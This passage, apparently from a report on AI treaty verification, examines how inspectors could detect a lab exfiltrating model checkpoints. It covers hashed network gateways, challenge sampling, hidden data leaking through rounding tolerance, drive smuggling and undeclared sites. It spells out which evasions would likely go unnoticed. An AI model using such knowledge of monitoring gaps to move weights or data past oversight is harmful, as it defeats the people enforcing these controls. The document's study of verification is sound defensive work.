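Data kept at a second declared site are the easiest case. In the comments on the online version of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a reader suggested requiring the hashes of data leaving one monitored data center to match the hashes of data entering another. Both ends would need to cut the data into the same pieces before hashing, and the paper lists the best size for those pieces as an open question. A training run spread over several sites exchanges too much data for this method. The paper's author, Naci Cankaya, replied that inspectors could instead sample the fibre links at random, so that the lab can't predict which link they will check.

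If the lab rents storage, the inspector depends on the provider's bills, which have the limits described earlier. The provider may not be independent of the lab, even if it is a separate company. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies cooperate to break an agreement. In that case, a domestic cloud provider's records would be no more reliable than the lab's own.

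A foreign operator may have no duty to answer an inspector. A treaty could require its members to help, but the lab could still rent storage from a company in a country that hasn't joined. In that case, the best evidence is a record made at the sending site before the data cross the border.

### Hashing everything that crosses the boundary

The most developed design for such a record comes from Cankaya and colleagues, who presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They assume a data center that mainly answers users' requests. The system uses the same procedure of recording hashes and checking a sample that the previous section described for encrypted files:

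1. Every link between the data center and the outside world passes through a device that the paper calls a Secure Gateway Device. It sits just behind the point where the data center removes the encryption used on the internet, so it normally handles readable data.
2. The device releases packets (the small units in which networks carry data) on a fixed schedule and overwrites the parts of their headers that a sender could otherwise choose freely. This removes most of the places where someone could hide a message outside the contents.
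3. A processor hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspector, over a separate fibre.
4. The lab stores the contents, along with a list of which prompts and answers belong to each hash.
5. When the inspector challenges a hash, the lab sends the matching data to a secure verification facility, which re-runs the work, rebuilds the packets and hashes them again. A match indicates that the data center really did that work.

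The passive splitters mentioned in the previous section divide the light in a fibre, so both sides can watch the same signal but neither can change it. The lab receives a copy of everything sent to the inspector and can check that it contains only hashes. The inspector can check the lab's components in the same way. The overwriting in step 2 needs random numbers, and if either side supplied them alone, it could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

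If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector challenges k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 percent and k = 3,200, the chance is 96 percent. The total amount of traffic doesn't appear in the formula, so a data center with ten times the traffic needs no more challenges to expose the same fraction.

The lab's side of the scheme takes a lot of storage. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, with every token sent separately in about 200 bytes of formatting. That makes 40 GB per second, or 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 TB. At 500 euros each, the drives would cost about 22.5 million euros, by their estimate less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

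This figure covers only the bare drives. At the price per petabyte of the complete research system mentioned earlier, the same capacity would cost about $224 million. But 1,260 petabytes is a deliberate overestimate. A lab could send several tokens together, or store only the tokens and rebuild the formatting when an inspector asks. Cankaya and colleagues think that such measures could reduce the amount by multiple orders of magnitude. The lab could also keep only a week of traffic, which is 24 petabytes at the full rate, but the inspector would then have only a week to choose what to check.

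Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that the upfront cost of taps between a data center and the outside world is less than 0.01 percent of the data center's. Tapping the traffic inside the data center, where checkpoints travel from the GPU servers to the disks, is harder because the volume is much larger.

### Would it notice one checkpoint leaving?

The 96 percent figure applies to a lab that misreports 0.1 percent of its traffic. At 1,260 petabytes a year, 0.1 percent is 1,260 TB, enough for 630 copies of the trillion-parameter model. A single copy is much harder to detect. The table gives the chance that 3,200 challenges, spread over a year and chosen in proportion to the volume of data, include at least one piece of a mislabeled transfer. The second column uses the paper's upper estimate of the traffic, and the third uses a hundredth of it.

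| What left under a false label | Traffic of 1,260 PB a year | Traffic of 12.6 PB a year |
|---|---|---|
| One weights-only file of a trillion-parameter model (2 TB) | 0.5% | 40% |
| One full checkpoint of the same model (12 TB) | 3% | 95% |
| The hidden run's 90 milestones, weights only (68 TB) | 16% | almost 100% |
| The same milestones as full checkpoints (410 TB) | 65% | almost 100% |
| Every save of the hidden run (8,200 TB) | almost 100% | almost 100% |

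With 3,200 challenges, the inspector would almost certainly catch a lab that moved a whole run's output off the site, but would probably miss one that moved only the finished weights. For a 90 percent chance of finding the 2 TB weights file in the larger traffic, the inspector needs about 1.45 million challenges a year, or 4,000 a day. That is impossible by hand but modest for an automated system, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* expects computers to screen millions of workloads daily.

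The inspector should also choose challenges by data volume, not packet count. A file transfer can use packets of up to 1,500 bytes, while the paper's single-token messages take about 200. If each hash covered the same number of packets, a file sent in 1,500-byte packets would have about one-seventh as many hashes as the same volume of single-token messages, and a challenge would be that much less likely to hit it.

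Under the same working paper's proposal, the lab could give the inspector a list that labels some ranges of hashes as answers to users and others as file downloads. This would narrow the search, because the inspector could ask about every large outgoing file, as long as the lab doesn't send thousands of them a month as ByteDance does. If the lab labeled the 2 TB as answers, it would be claiming ten billion tokens that its chips never produced. The assumed 100,000 GPUs can generate that many in 50 seconds, so chip accounting is too rough to show that the claim is false, and only a challenge would expose it.

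Traffic volume is another clue, and it can be measured without access to the contents. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* discusses limits on how much data may leave and how fast, and notes that Anthropic uses such limits to help protect its model weights from theft. A site that sends out 12.6 petabytes a year averages 0.4 GB per second. A checkpoint leaving at 100 gigabits per second would raise that about thirtyfold for almost three minutes, which any traffic monitor would register. Spread over a month, the same file would add only 0.2 percent to the average, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. At a site like ByteDance's, even the fast transfer would look normal.

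As with re-run training, rounding differences mean that the verification facility can't always reproduce a model's answers exactly, so it has to accept small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a dishonest lab could use this tolerance to send about 0.1 bits of other information per token. For 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send 2 TB in under five days. This worst case assumes that the lab controls every answer the site sends. The leak would largely disappear if the facility could reproduce the answers bit for bit, and Cankaya and colleagues cite DeepSeek's published software as evidence that this is possible at scale without much slowdown.

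*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related design for the same problem, in which the inspector tests how well a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs. The better it predicts them, the less other information the outputs can contain.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built their device, and they leave several problems to others:

- They don't stop hidden training itself, only the removal of its results.
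- They assume that someone guards the building, so that no data can leave by another route.
- They don't limit hidden information that enters the data center.
- They don't address computing sites that the lab never declared.

The device also hashes only the contents of the packets, not the headers, which contain the addresses. The inspector's hashes can therefore help establish what data left the site, but finding out where the data went requires records from the lab or the recipient.

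### Controlling drives

A person carrying a drive can bypass every network tap. *A system overview* therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, of everyone who enters or leaves, and of the equipment they touch inside. Inspectors would check seals and other components at random. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) adds unannounced inspections and suggests guards from several organizations who watch each other. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers already have security cameras, and that the IAEA uses tamper-evident ones. They also propose comparing a building with its design documents to rule out hidden rooms. Their proposal is aimed at undeclared computing clusters, but a hidden room full of disks would be smaller and need much less power.

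MIRI also recommends opening some of the servers, which interrupts their work but can reveal hard drives that the lab didn't declare. This works well for widespread violations. By the formula above, opening 300 randomly chosen servers gives a 95 percent chance of finding a problem that affects 1 percent of them. But a checkpoint can fit on one drive. A site with 100,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers, so opening 300 of them gives only a 2.4 percent chance of finding a single undeclared drive.

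Checking drives at the door is more practical because few should ever leave. In the earlier example of a lab with 40 petabytes in three copies, about 64 drives fail each year. An inspector could record each failed drive's serial number and either watch the lab destroy it or keep it under seal. The lab would also need permission to return rented equipment or move a storage system, and the inspector could check those drives against the inventory before they left. This depends on the guards finding any drive someone tries to smuggle out.

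Data could also leave by radio, sound or power lines. MIRI concludes that inspectors don't need to block such signals completely, because large models would take too long to send. At 5 kilobits per second, sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in an 8-bit format would take more than three years, and sending the 2 TB file would take about a century. MIRI's first estimate, after three weeks of research, is that the parts for such defenses would cost less than 1 percent of the cluster. Limiting signals to this speed protects against the removal of whole models but not of small files, since the 31 MB adapter described in the previous section would take only 14 hours to send.

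### Sites the inspector does not know about

Another reader of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* objected that the scheme fails if a government and its companies can build data centers that the inspector does not know about. Cankaya agreed that this is a very important problem but left it out of scope. He said the solutions are probably more political than technical.

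An undeclared storage site would be almost impossible to find by searching. The 40-petabyte system that Lockwood described draws 26.4 kW. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites Pilz and Heim's estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide draw more than 100 kW, and adds that hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses can have similar loads. The storage system would draw about a quarter of the power of the smallest of those data centers. A few drives in an office would have no detectable signature.

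A lab that copies a checkpoint to a secret site probably wants to use it, though, and for that it needs AI chips. Recent research on hidden sites looks for the chips, the buildings and the electricity supply:

- **Chip sales.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies partly on sales records to find computing equipment that nobody reported. It argues that even classified government programs will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.
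- **Satellites.** The draft treaty expects large data centers and their power lines to be visible from above. Scher and Thiergart agree that satellites can detect construction, but they doubt that images can separate AI data centers from others, or always from other industrial buildings. Infrared images may help, since a data center in constant use stays at a similar temperature all day.
- **Electricity.** *How to Catch a GPU* notes that a utility can see a constant load of 10 MW, but that factories, paper mills and large hospitals draw as much. Pilz and Heim put the number of data centers above that size at 335 to 1,325, probably an undercount.

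A large cluster is harder to hide at sea than it may seem. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied a training run on the seabed with the equivalent of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, which would draw 150 to 200 MW. They found that satellites would probably not detect its heat, except in shallow or calm water. Its construction would be much easier to notice, because only about 60 ships lay submarine cables and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables it would need. Large training runs also need constant repairs, which would bring ships back to the site. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings easier ways to hide a cluster.

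A lab could also spread the chips over many small sites. The draft treaty required registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, so a lab could have trained a model on a network of smaller clusters without registering them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also registering any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of chip memory. According to MIRI's simulations, this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites, or tens of thousands in total. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, since technicians would have to visit every site and any of them could report it. But the simulator extrapolates from smaller published experiments, and MIRI had not yet published the full report when it released this summary in April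 2026.

The same argument is weaker for a copied checkpoint that the lab only wants to run. A trillion-parameter model needs 2,000 GB of chip memory for its 16-bit weights, more than the proposed limit. In an 8-bit format it needs 1,000 GB, so one small unregistered cluster could hold it, and a few technicians could keep it running.
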